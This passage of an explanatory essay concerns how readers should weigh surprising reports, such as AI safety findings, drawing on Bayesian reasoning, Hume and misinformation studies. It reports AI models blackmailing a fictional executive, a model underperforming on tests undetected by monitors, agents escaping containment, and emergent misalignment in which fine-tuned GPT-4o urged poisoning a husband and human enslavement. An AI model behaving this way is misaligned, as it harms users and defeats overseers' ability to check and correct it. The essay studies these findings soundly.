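P(report if false) = 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.157

The report is about 5.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.0204 by 5.2 gives odds of about 0.106, or a probability of about 10%. The reader should take the claim much more seriously than before but still think it is probably false.

The same report should also change the reader's opinion of the company. Imagine 100,000 situations like this one, with the claim true in 2,000 and false in 98,000. The table counts the reports the reader would hear.

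| Who makes the report | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | 1,330 | 686 |
| Promoter | 300 | 14,700 |

Of the 17,016 reports, 1,630 are true, which is the 10% already calculated. Only 2,016 come from reliable sources, so the reader's trust in the company should fall from 70% to about 12%. Most such reports come from promoters, because a reliable source rarely has reason to report something so improbable, while a promoter does it half the time.

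If the reader had instead given the claim a 50% chance at the start, one report from the same company would have raised that to about 84%, and trust would have fallen only from 70% to 69%. Only the reader's expectations differ between the two cases, since the company and the quality of its evidence are the same.

### More sources, and what independence requires

If a second company of the same kind made the same report, the probability of the 2% claim would rise from 10% to about 35%, and a third company's report would raise it to about 74%. Each report multiplies the odds by 5.2. This assumes the reports are independent in the sense that, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one company reported it doesn't change the probability that another would.

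The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* recounts the mathematician Charles Babbage's 1837 argument that, however improbable an event is, enough independent witnesses who tell the truth more often than not can outweigh the improbability. It also warns against casually assuming that witnesses are independent. Ahmed replied to Babbage in 2015 that real witnesses are never fully independent, but conceded that their reports can still add up if each new one provides enough further evidence.

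In the worked example, if three news sites rewrite one company's press release, the reader has only one report and should keep the claim's probability at 10%. Suppose instead that three companies run separate tests but share a commercial culture, so that either all three are reliable or all three are promoters. Their reports would raise the probability to only about 26%, compared with 74% if the companies were independent.

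Agreement between independent sources also restores trust in the one that reported first. The reader's trust in the first company falls from 70% to 12% after its own report, then rises to 32% when a second company agrees and 62% when a third does. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) found this U-shaped path in people's judgements. Participants trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely and more as others agreed. Trust fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same poor school.

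### How a surprising claim costs its source trust

The worked example is a variant of a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003. In their version, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. A report lowers the listener's trust in the source if the listener thought it less than 50% likely, and raises it if the listener thought it more than 50% likely. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with one by Erik Olsson in which a source can also be "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than right. A listener who thinks a source is anti-reliable should treat its report as evidence for the opposite.

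Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 131 participants, most of them recruited through a Swedish university, read about sources such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, or Michael, a drug addict. They rated each source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim from that source. Some participants read expected claims, such as that drinking a lot is good for a severe cough, while others read unexpected claims, such as that Valium is good for a severe cough. On average, ratings rose by 0.45 points after expected claims and fell by 1.12 after unexpected ones.

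When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by 0.20, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so this result is inconclusive. The unexpected claims may not have been surprising enough. Before learning who made them, people from the same online pool had rated them 4.3 out of 10 for convincingness, compared with 3.0 in the Swedish sample. A claim that seems almost as likely to be true as false should barely affect trust.

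In a further experiment, 416 people read that Michael had made an expected or an unexpected claim, with no mention of his reliability. They then rated a second, neutral claim from him about a new heart medicine, and found it less convincing, by 0.64 points out of 10, when his first claim had been unexpected. The effect is larger in the worked example. If the company whose trust fell to 12% now reports something ordinary that the reader thinks 50% likely, the report raises that probability to only 56%. It would have raised it to 84% before trust fell. A laboratory that publishes one strange true finding may therefore find it harder to convince people of its next, ordinary one.

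None of the participants knew that Michael's surprising claims were false. They trusted him less because his claims departed from their expectations, which is sensible if those expectations are accurate but harmful otherwise. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model solves the problem of learning whom to trust when reports are the only evidence.

Even agreement between experts can arouse suspicion. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, surveyed 2,545 US adults. A control group of 847 imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely it was that humans are changing the climate, and how skilled and how biased the scientists who agreed were. For every extra percentage point of agreement, belief rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point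 scale and perceived skill by 0.15, but perceived bias also rose, by 0.11. Both inferences make sense, because scientists can agree closely when they are good at finding the truth or when they share the same bias.

When agreement among climate scientists went from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change, although some of these changes are probably noise because the step was so small. Across three samples, changed views of the scientists accounted for 9% to 45% of the effect of agreement on belief. Another group first read about the institutional checks on bias in climate science, but this made little difference to how biased they thought the scientists were. The study concerns consensus on a familiar subject, so it doesn't measure reactions to a single strange result. But it suggests that when several AI companies issue the same warning, some listeners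 will take it as a sign of shared bias.

### What an inventor can choose

Someone who invents a finding can choose one that readers already half expect. In the worked example, one report of such a finding would raise the reader's belief in it to 84% and barely reduce their trust in the inventor. If a researcher reported a true finding that the reader considered 2% likely, belief in it would rise to 10% and the researcher would lose most of the reader's trust. Researchers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, but they cannot replace a result with a more believable one.

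Knowing the field doesn't remove the advantage an invented story has over a true one. Readers who knew about reward hacking had better reason than most to believe Colonel Hamilton's drone story, so they were more vulnerable to this falsehood.

People who invent stories do not always try to make them plausible, though, because many want attention. Hume thought that people enjoy surprise and wonder so much that they accept absurd stories more readily than moderately unusual ones. His examples included travellers' tales of sea monsters and village gossip that two young people will marry because someone has seen them together twice. Sensible people, he wrote, ignore such gossip until they have better evidence. If many of the strangest reports are inventions of this kind, readers are justified in giving strange reports a low starting probability. The drone, Facebook and TaskRabbit stories fit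 this pattern, but they are weak evidence about inventions in general, because dull false stories seldom become famous enough for anyone to correct.

*Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) shows another way that the content of the invention matters. The probability of an event should be compared with the probability of a false report of that particular event. Imagine a newspaper that occasionally misprints the winning number in a large lottery. The holder of the printed number should clearly believe the report, although Hume's rule implies otherwise because a misprint is much more likely than any given ticket winning. A misprint could have produced any of the other numbers, and in Millican's example a true report of this ticket's number is ninety-nine times more likely than a false one.

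In the worked example, the promoter made the report half the time. The next table shows what happens if a promoter is less likely to invent this particular story and everything else stays the same.

| Chance that a promoter makes this report | Claim after one report | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 10% | 28% | 40% |
| 2% | 51% | 77% |

In the last row, the reader's trust in the source rises above its initial 70%, even though the reader first gave the claim a 2% chance of being true. An improbable claim therefore damages trust in its source only if it is something a promoter would say. Many people could independently invent an AI that kills its operator, but few would invent the detail that GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether once the researchers removed one of two pressures. This advantage is limited, because a skilled liar can add odd details to seem credible.

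Surprising results that researchers publish in good faith also deserve some doubt. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported that when it tried to repeat 100 published experiments, the more surprising results held up less often. One reason, by Bayes' rule, is that when few of the surprising ideas researchers test are right, flukes make up a larger share of the positive results.

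When a result fails to replicate, the researchers usually did see what they described, but it was a fluke or depended on conditions that the repeat did not share. The original finding is still true, not made up, even if readers are right to doubt that it would happen again. Chance cannot plausibly explain a model blackmailing in 96 of 100 runs.

### Developers as witnesses

Many AI safety findings come from companies that sell AI, and Hume listed a stake in the matter among the reasons to suspect a witness. A frightening result may win a company attention or investment, but by Bayes' rule this motive weakens a report only to the extent that it makes the company more likely to publish the report if it is false.

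Some reports also harm the company that makes them. Courts in many countries give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. If a promoter would make a damaging report only 10% of the time, the middle row of the table applies, and the claim has a 28% probability of being true, compared with 10% for an attractive claim.

Depending on the finding, a safety report can be advertising, an embarrassing admission, or both. A company that calls its model too capable to release is also advertising it. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors detecting it is harder to read as advertising, since it exposes a weakness in the company's own checks. In the 16-model study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate, and a company would not invent that result to embarrass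 its rivals. The Hugging Face attack showed both that the agents were capable and that a company had failed to contain them, and some commentators called it promotion.

Admissions can be strategic as well. A company that sells itself as the careful one gains something by confessing a fault, and if the public rewards candour, promoters will learn to imitate it. Guessing at motives therefore tells readers little about whether a report is true. Hume suggested a more useful test, which is whether the witnesses have a reputation to lose and are reporting public events, where others would be bound to detect a lie. Anthropic took that risk when it published code that outsiders could run on other companies' models. It would have risked much less by releasing only a summary. Even a company that makes a credible admission may be keeping quiet about a worse failure.

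### When doubt becomes an error

A reader who raises the probability of a claim from 2% to 10% after one report and calls it "probably false" has reasoned correctly, even if the claim turns out to be true. If 2% was a fair starting estimate, about nine in ten such claims will be false. Hume likewise thought that the Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost had reasoned correctly.

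The starting figure may be too low, however. Someone who knows AI mainly from films may doubt a report because it resembles a film, when the better comparison is with what models have done in other tests. Raising the starting figure to about 16% would be enough to make the claim more likely true than false after a single report from the company in the example. Someone who knows of ten documented cases of reward hacking and still gives an eleventh a 2% chance of being true is ignoring evidence.

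Another mistake is to count the same surprise twice. The reader's trust in the company fell to 12% because the claim was improbable. If the reader then judges the same report again with only 12% trust in its source, the claim's probability drops from 10% to about 2.5%, almost where it began. The first calculation already accounted for the claim's improbability, though it feels natural to reason that "only a hype merchant would say that, so I can ignore it."

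Some people go further and treat a report from a distrusted source as evidence against the claim. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, unreliable sources lowered belief in their claims by 0.72 points out of 10 in one sample of 99 people and by 1.73 in another of 79. Lowering belief is reasonable only if the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. A promoter who would make the claim whether or not it was true provides no evidence, so in the worked example even complete distrust would leave the claim's probability at 2%. If an AI company's report that models blackmail makes someone surer that they don't, that person is assuming the company is more likely to report blackmail when models don't do it than when they do.

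Readers are also wrong to keep doubting at the same level after independent confirmation. After the third independent report, the claim is 74% likely to be true, so a reader who still rejects it holds the less probable view. If many travellers from different countries, with nothing to gain, had described ice to the prince, he could no longer have claimed to reason justly. A determined doubter can keep rejecting the claim by assuming that each new witness is another promoter, only because that witness agrees with the last one.

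## Experiments in which people sort true news from false

Experiments can measure how much people doubt true reports in practice. Participants usually read a mix of true and false news headlines, often laid out like Facebook posts, and judge how accurate each one is.

### How well people do on average

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles. The 194,438 participants came from 40 countries, though 34% were in the United States and 54% in Europe. They judged 2,167 different news items, about 20 each.

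The researchers measured discernment by subtracting the average accuracy rating of false news from that of true news. To measure bias, they calculated the error for each kind of news, or how far people's ratings were from perfect, and subtracted the error on false news from the error on true news. If people accept 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones, the errors are 50 and 20 points, a difference of 30. A positive difference is a scepticism bias, meaning people doubt true news more than they believe false news.

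Discernment averaged 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and the scepticism bias 0.32. If ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a true story would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a false one about 79% of the time. The scepticism bias was also less consistent, with positive values in 203 of the 303 results, compared with 298 for discernment. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual answers were available, 80% showed some discernment and 59% leaned towards doubt.

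Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments and found no overall bias towards belief or doubt. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones. Results varied widely between experiments, with participants leaning towards belief in some and towards doubt in others.

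The American samples probably don't explain the disagreement, because Pfänder and Altay found about the same bias inside and outside the United States. The answer scales may explain some of it. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the scepticism bias was 0.51 in studies with four-point scales, about 0.22 with yes-or-no questions and close to zero with seven-point scales. On a graded scale, a person who hesitantly accepts every true story and firmly rejects every false one shows a scepticism bias despite judging every story correctly. Some of the measured scepticism is therefore hesitation in accepting true news, which is less worrying than rejecting it.

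### Harder and easier tests

In early 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, ran a survey in the form of a game called Truth Quest. In it, 40,765 adults in 21 countries each marked 28 claims as true or false (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024, *The OECD Truth Quest Survey*). The claims looked like social media posts and were about health, the environment or international affairs.

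On average, players got 60% right, a little above the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 56% of true claims and 61% of false and misleading ones. True claims were harder to identify in every country except Brazil, Colombia and the United States. Americans recognised 63% of true claims, while Japanese players recognised only 51%.

The main results cover a pool of 54 claims, of which 18 were true. Someone who couldn't tell true claims from false ones would still beat the average player by answering "false" to every claim in the pool, which would score 67%. The players did not know the proportions, so they couldn't have chosen this strategy on purpose.

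Americans did much better on political news in a series of quizzes by the economists Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat, according to *Research*, a Journalist's Resource article about their work. Nearly 8,000 adults took part between 2019 and 2022. Journalists chose the most important recent political stories from a news agency and wrote plausible fakes. One fake said that President Biden had signed a bill requiring schools to teach climate change. Other fakes came from Snopes, a fact-checking site. Participants picked the real headlines 75% of the time and the fake ones 25% of the time.

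Participants picked 75% of the real headlines on average, which doesn't show how many people can reliably tell real political headlines from fake ones. The article's title nevertheless says that three in four US adults can. Participants also saw the real headlines within days or weeks of publication, so many could have answered from memory. The quizzes therefore tested how closely people followed the news as well as how well they judged it.

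The next table converts the published percentages into d' for discernment and c for bias, where a positive c means a tendency to doubt. The last row covers twelve Truth Quest claims, half of them true, that the language model GPT-4 wrote for the OECD team.

| Test | True items accepted | False items accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and Prat's political quizzes | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
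| 31 pooled US experiments | 69% | 33% | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Truth Quest, main scores | 56% | 39% | 0.43 | +0.06 |
| Truth Quest, claims by GPT-4 | 63% | 26% | 0.98 | +0.16 |

These figures are rough because group percentages tend to understate individual discernment. Sultan and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between people and between headlines, gives 1.19 where the table has 0.93. The choice of claims still clearly matters a great deal, since the same Truth Quest players appear more than twice as discerning when GPT-4 wrote the claims.

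Maertens and colleagues also used AI to write the false headlines in their twenty-headline Misinformation Susceptibility Test. Respondents in its YouGov poll averaged 65%, but scores differed widely by age. Scientific American reports that Americans under 45 averaged 12 right out of 20, while older ones averaged 15. Among those aged 18 to 29, 36% got 10 or fewer right, compared with 9% of those aged 65 and over. Sultan and colleagues likewise found that older adults were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and more inclined to answer "false".

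Readers may be able to sort some of the test's headlines correctly just by rejecting anything lurid. One real headline is "Morocco's King Appoints Committee Chief to Fight Poverty and Inequality", and a fake one is about certain vaccines being full of dangerous chemicals and toxins. Anyone who sorted headlines this way would also reject the true finding that AI models blackmailed a fictional executive.

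### Whether people know when they are wrong

In two surveys for *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021), a total of 8,285 Americans rated the accuracy of headlines and estimated how their ability to judge news compared with that of other Americans. Three in four overrated themselves, and the average respondent's estimate was 22 percentiles too high. The correlation between estimated and actual ability was only 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other.

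The worst performers overrated themselves most. Those in the bottom quarter placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile, while those in the top quarter underrated themselves, placing themselves at the 74th. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because if almost everyone gives a similar estimate regardless of ability, the people at the bottom will be furthest above their true rank.

Truth Quest gave a similar result. Before the first claim, players said how confident they were that they could recognise false and misleading content online. Those who felt confident scored 61%, and those who did not scored 60%.

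Both studies measured confidence in a general ability, but a person can misjudge their rank among other Americans and still know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, tested whether people know this about their answers. They showed 500 people 70 true and 70 false headlines. After each one, participants said whether they believed it and rated their confidence in that answer on a four-point scale.

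Participants in every demographic group the researchers examined had good insight into their own accuracy. When they mistook a false headline for a true one, they tended to know they might be wrong. Dobbs and colleagues suggest that Lyons and colleagues may have underestimated people's insight by asking only one or two questions about ability and having people compare themselves with others.

*Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026) measured people's general confidence and their confidence in specific judgments. To measure general confidence, the researchers showed participants six very blurred images, asked what each one was, and then asked how many they thought they had got right. The task was so hard that people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. Participants then judged ten true and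 ten false headlines and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7.

In a first sample of 503 people, those with more general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but this result did not recur in a second sample of 498. Confidence in a particular answer was associated with better discernment in both samples. This link was most consistent for true headlines, which participants were more likely to accept when they felt sure of their answer. People who wrongly rejected a true headline therefore tended to be less certain than those who accepted it, and may be easier to persuade than their answers suggest.

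People may be less able to tell whether their judgments are accurate when news is unclear. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* reports an experiment in which confidence did not reliably predict accuracy at any level. People were more likely to be confident but wrong about news that was vaguely worded or divided opinion. Short reports of AI safety findings are often vague. For example, a headline that an AI "tried to escape" could refer to an attempt on a real computer system or to one within a story that researchers gave the model.

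None of these experiments provides a full calibration curve. To produce one, researchers would need to ask participants for their confidence as a percentage instead of using scales with verbal labels such as "very confident".

### Science, technology and surprise

News experiments rarely test science or technology stories separately. Pfänder and Altay compared political news, COVID-19 news and a mixed category that included health, science, economics, history and military matters. They found no clear differences in scepticism between these categories, and at most slightly lower discernment for politics. Truth Quest scores were also similar across topics, at 61% for health and 59% for both the environment and international affairs.

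*Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* (2021), a review by Bryanov and Vziatysheva, cites an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues in which people judged political news more accurately than science or health news. The review suggests that this is because people know more about politics. That would put AI safety findings at a disadvantage, since most people know even less about them than about health, but the larger comparisons lend little support to a difference between topics.

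People's confidence may vary by subject more than their accuracy does. *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic* (Lisi, 2023) describes a study by Fischer and colleagues in which Germans judged statements about climate science and about science in general. Their confidence was a weaker guide to their accuracy on climate science than on science in general, possibly because misinformation about climate change had made them less able to tell what they knew from what they didn't. It is unknown whether this would happen with AI. In PsyPost's *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency, study finds*, Michael Geers, who studies people's insight into their judgements of political misinformation, said nobody knew whether his team's results extended beyond politics.

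There is little direct evidence on whether people reject surprising true claims more often than ordinary ones. A good test would have one group rate how surprising each claim is and another group judge whether it is true. Researchers could then compare how often people reject surprising and ordinary claims, separately for true and false ones.

Truth Quest comes close, by accident, to testing whether people reject true claims that are surprising. The OECD team asked GPT-4 for a "surprising" true claim and a piece of disinformation on each theme. Players accepted 63% of GPT-4's true claims, 7 percentage points more than the share they accepted of true claims written by people. If surprise led to rejection, one would expect the opposite. However, there were only six such GPT-4 claims, nobody reported checking whether players found them surprising, and GPT-4's wording may have made them sound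 more credible.

In six experiments with 2,619 participants, Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar. Familiarity made them more accurate on true headlines and less accurate on false ones, with no clear effect on how well they told the two apart. People are therefore likely to doubt an unfamiliar true finding more than a well-known one. This is only indirect evidence about surprise, since a headline can be unfamiliar without being strange. Participants also reported their own familiarity, and some may have called a headline familiar because they found it believable.

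Political news offers another partial comparison. In 31 samples, Pfänder and Altay compared headlines that suited participants' politics with headlines that did not. The unwelcome headlines raised the scepticism bias by 0.78, from −0.20 to 0.58, but had no clear effect on discernment. People were more sceptical of unwelcome news, whether it was true or false. Someone enthusiastic about AI may likewise doubt a safety finding because it is unwelcome, even if it isn't especially surprising.

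### Journalists and other communication professionals

There is little evidence that journalists are better than the public at telling true news from false. USC Annenberg's *AI proves 'Those who know, know'* describes a small online survey in which journalists, educators and media experts judged real and AI-written headlines about climate change. Scores ranged from zero to seven out of seven, and journalists who knew the subject did especially well. The article doesn't give the number of participants or compare them with the general public, so it can't show whether journalists are more discerning than other people.

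## Tests of whether people can predict surprising results

In news-sorting experiments, people judge claims that someone has already made. Researchers can also ask people to predict an experiment's result, which measures how strange the result seems without any report to trust or distrust. In AI safety, the closest thing to a direct test of this kind came just before researchers announced emergent misalignment in February 2025.

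### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that a model shows after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, and their colleagues found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, by training the finished model a little further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for computer code. Each request came with an answer that had a security flaw and no warning about it.

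The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. When they asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It also rated its own alignment with human values at only 40, so they began asking it about other subjects. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it gave alarming answers to harmless questions. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

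In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (Qureshi, 2026), Evans discusses the control experiments. When the team removed the security flaws from the training examples, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the team kept the flawed code but had users request it for a security class. The misalignment seems to have depended on the model giving flawed code to people who had not asked for it and might not notice, since the flaws alone were not enough to cause it.

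### The survey of researchers

Before publishing, the team showed researchers who did not know its findings a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones. The researchers judged how surprising each result would be. Evans reported when he announced the discovery on X that the researchers had found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's mentions of Hitler and its hostility towards humans.

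This survey is the closest known test to the missing experiment on AI safety findings, because its list included invented results that served roughly as foils. The team does not appear to have published the number of respondents, the list or the ratings, and in 2026 Evans described it to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey". Without the ratings of the invented results, nobody outside the team can tell whether respondents found the real ones more surprising. If researchers found everything on the list surprising, that would show only that they expected little to happen.

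It is also doubtful that Betley and Evans's team pre-registered the survey, meaning that it recorded its plan before collecting any answers. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a paper by other researchers at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, calls it "a pre-registered survey of experts" in its abstract, but the team doesn't seem to have described it that way. The team used the word "preregistered" for 48 of the questions it put to its models, so the other researchers may have confused those questions with the survey.

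Even a well-documented survey of this kind would measure surprise, not disbelief. The researchers' surprise suggests that some people would doubt emergent misalignment, but it doesn't show how many would have called a report of it false. The survey also included only researchers.

### How strong the effect is

Some doubts about emergent misalignment concern its size. *Nature* published the study in 2026 along with its peer reviews. In the review file, which has the paper's earlier title, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most about 3% of the preregistered questions. The team replied that the newer GPT-4.1 had much higher rates and that the effect's existence mattered more than its exact rate.

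The supplement to the published version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports that the effect is stronger in larger models and almost absent in the small GPT-4o-mini. Evans suggests that a weaker model may not understand why a hidden flaw harms an inexperienced user. But researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers from smaller models up to 40% of the time when they replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports.

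Other teams have since reproduced the basic effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports it in all four models tested, on each of three datasets, although some of the models had behaved unusually well before the harmful training. Anthropic found a similar effect in a more realistic setting, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to deceive users and sabotage safety research.

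Some later claims about the effect have held up less well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced emergent misalignment in one open model and at first seemed to cure it with only 40 good examples. They noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared.

Measured misalignment rates also depend on how researchers score the answers, usually with another AI model as the judge. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers in different ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice from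 its training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

These criticisms make it harder to say what a correct prediction would have been, though they are no reason to think anyone invented the result. About 94% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the larger set of questions were not misaligned, so a researcher who expected mostly decent answers would have been right, even if they also wrongly expected the model never to recommend poisoning a husband.

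### Calling the result obvious

After the announcement, several people on X wrote that they would have expected the result. One argued that the researchers had deliberately trained a model to work against its users in one area, so it was natural for the behaviour to spread to others. Evans replied that the team had surveyed researchers who did not know the results and "found that they did *not* expect them". The critic accepted this as a fair answer but disagreed with the surveyed researchers.

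Some people had come close to predicting emergent misalignment. In 2023, people on internet forums discussed the Waluigi effect, named after a villain in Nintendo's Mario games, which is the idea that training a chatbot to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Evans nevertheless told Qureshi that he knew of no theory that had predicted emergent misalignment. Both accounts can be right, because the Waluigi effect is vague. It fits a model that turns nasty after being trained to write insecure code, but it does not predict that training on the same code is mostly harmless when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code.

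*Nature*'s referees also disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called it "very surprising". Another argued that it was not, because earlier research had found that a single pattern of activity inside a model largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training could easily switch refusal off everywhere. The team replied that this explained a different result. A model that has stopped refusing will help someone who wants to do harm, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. The fine-tuned GPT-4o refused to explain how to make napalm, which supports the team's reply.

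By August 2026, the effect looked predictable to some researchers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly a model represented test questions and the harmful training examples before it was trained on those examples. The more a question resembled the examples, the more evil the model's answers to it became after training. The average correlation between a question's distance from the examples and the evilness of the answers was −0.73. This helps predict where the harm will appear, but the correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, and individual answers would be harder to predict. The result does not show that anyone could have foreseen the effect in 2024, because Li and colleagues already knew that it existed and what to measure.

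### Real findings and their opposites

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once a result is known, to think one would have predicted it. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated it in a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War. He listed several supposed findings and explained why each might seem too obvious to be worth the research. One was that soldiers from the countryside were in better spirits than soldiers from cities, because rural people were used to hardship. He then revealed that the study had found the opposite in every case. Lazarsfeld did this to make a point, and he did not measure how many readers he had fooled.

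Daphna Baratz later tested the idea for a doctoral thesis at Stanford University. She gave students social science findings, some real and some reversed, and asked whether they would have predicted each one. One real finding and its reversal were about whether regular churchgoers have more or fewer children than other people. The students tended to say they would have predicted whichever version they had read.

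In *The Obviousness of Social and Educational Research Results* (1991), the educational psychologist Nathaniel Gage discussed her results alongside research that Lilian Wong published in full in 1995. Wong used 12 findings about teaching in schools. Students and experienced teachers who read reversed findings rated about half of them as obvious. Other participants saw each finding beside its opposite and had to choose the real one. For 8 of the 12, most chose the wrong one. Their poor score is partly due to Wong's choice of findings, since people would do better on findings that match common sense. But it shows that how obvious a finding feels is a poor guide to whether it is true, even for people who work in the field.

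A reversed finding is an unusually good foil, because the fake has the same subject, length and style as the real one. Researchers could reverse AI safety findings in this way. For example, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Researchers could show half the participants that result and the other half its opposite. If both groups found their version equally believable, they would have shown no ability to tell the real result from the reversed one.

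The same person can react to a finding first with disbelief and later with hindsight bias. They might dismiss a report about an evil chatbot as invented, then hear that several laboratories have confirmed it and decide that it was obvious all along. Few people write down their first reaction, so most have nothing to remind them that they were wrong, and they may be just as ready to dismiss the next strange report.

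### Predictions of Milgram's result

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, avoided this problem by collecting predictions from people who did not know his results. In his best-known experiment, published in 1963, a researcher told each participant to give another man an electric shock whenever the man made a mistake in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the other man was working with Milgram. When Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students, they predicted on average that about 1% of participants would continue to the strongest shock, 450 volts. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) did.

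Forty psychiatrists did no better at predicting the result of a later version, in which participants could hear the man protesting. They expected about one person in a thousand to give the strongest shock, but 25 of the 40 participants did. The psychiatrists' knowledge of human behaviour did not help them foresee this, much as knowledge of AI apparently did not help the researchers Evans's team surveyed. Milgram did not ask them whether they would have believed a report of the true figure.

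Later critics have argued that many of Milgram's participants saw through the deception. In his own follow-up survey, only a little over half said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. People make the same objection to AI safety tests in which the model may recognise that the situation is artificial. Milgram's participants did press the switches, but the objection affects how far the 65% result applies outside the laboratory.

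### Predicting which studies will replicate

Researchers have tested laypeople on a different question, whether a published result will appear again when other scientists repeat the study. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave people short, plain descriptions of 27 studies, about half of which had replicated. Participants were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also saw an explanation of how strong the original statistical evidence was.

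People did much worse without an expert's plain summary. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, showed 405 online workers the original abstracts and methods of 89 psychology studies, with about 50 people judging each one. Only 36 of the studies (40%) had replicated, but the average prediction was a 69% chance of replication, and the group's average was above 50% for every study. If these averages are treated as yes-or-no answers, the group accepted every study, showing an extreme bias towards belief and no discernment, and scored worse than if it had rejected them all.

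The participants also trusted a study more when they found it easy to understand, as the next table shows.

| How well the participant understood the abstract | Responses | Average predicted chance of replication | Share that had replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 439 | 61% | 52% |
| Well enough for a rough guess | 1,053 | 65% | 44% |
| In general terms | 1,806 | 70% | 41% |
| Clearly | 1,160 | 74% | 32% |

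As understanding increased, people predicted success more often, but actual success fell. The fall may be partly due to chance, because the relationship was not statistically significant when Wang and colleagues compared whole studies instead of individual responses. The rise in predicted success is clearer. It suggests that describing AI research plainly, which makes a result easier to judge, may also make people more likely to believe it whether or not it is sound.

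Participants gave lower chances of replicating to studies whose findings surprised them, with a correlation of −0.32 across the 89 studies. But their surprise did not reliably indicate which studies had failed. About two-thirds of the responses rated the main finding as completely or somewhat unsurprising, although most of the studies had not replicated. Participants gave these ratings after reading the findings, so hindsight bias may have made the findings seem more ordinary.

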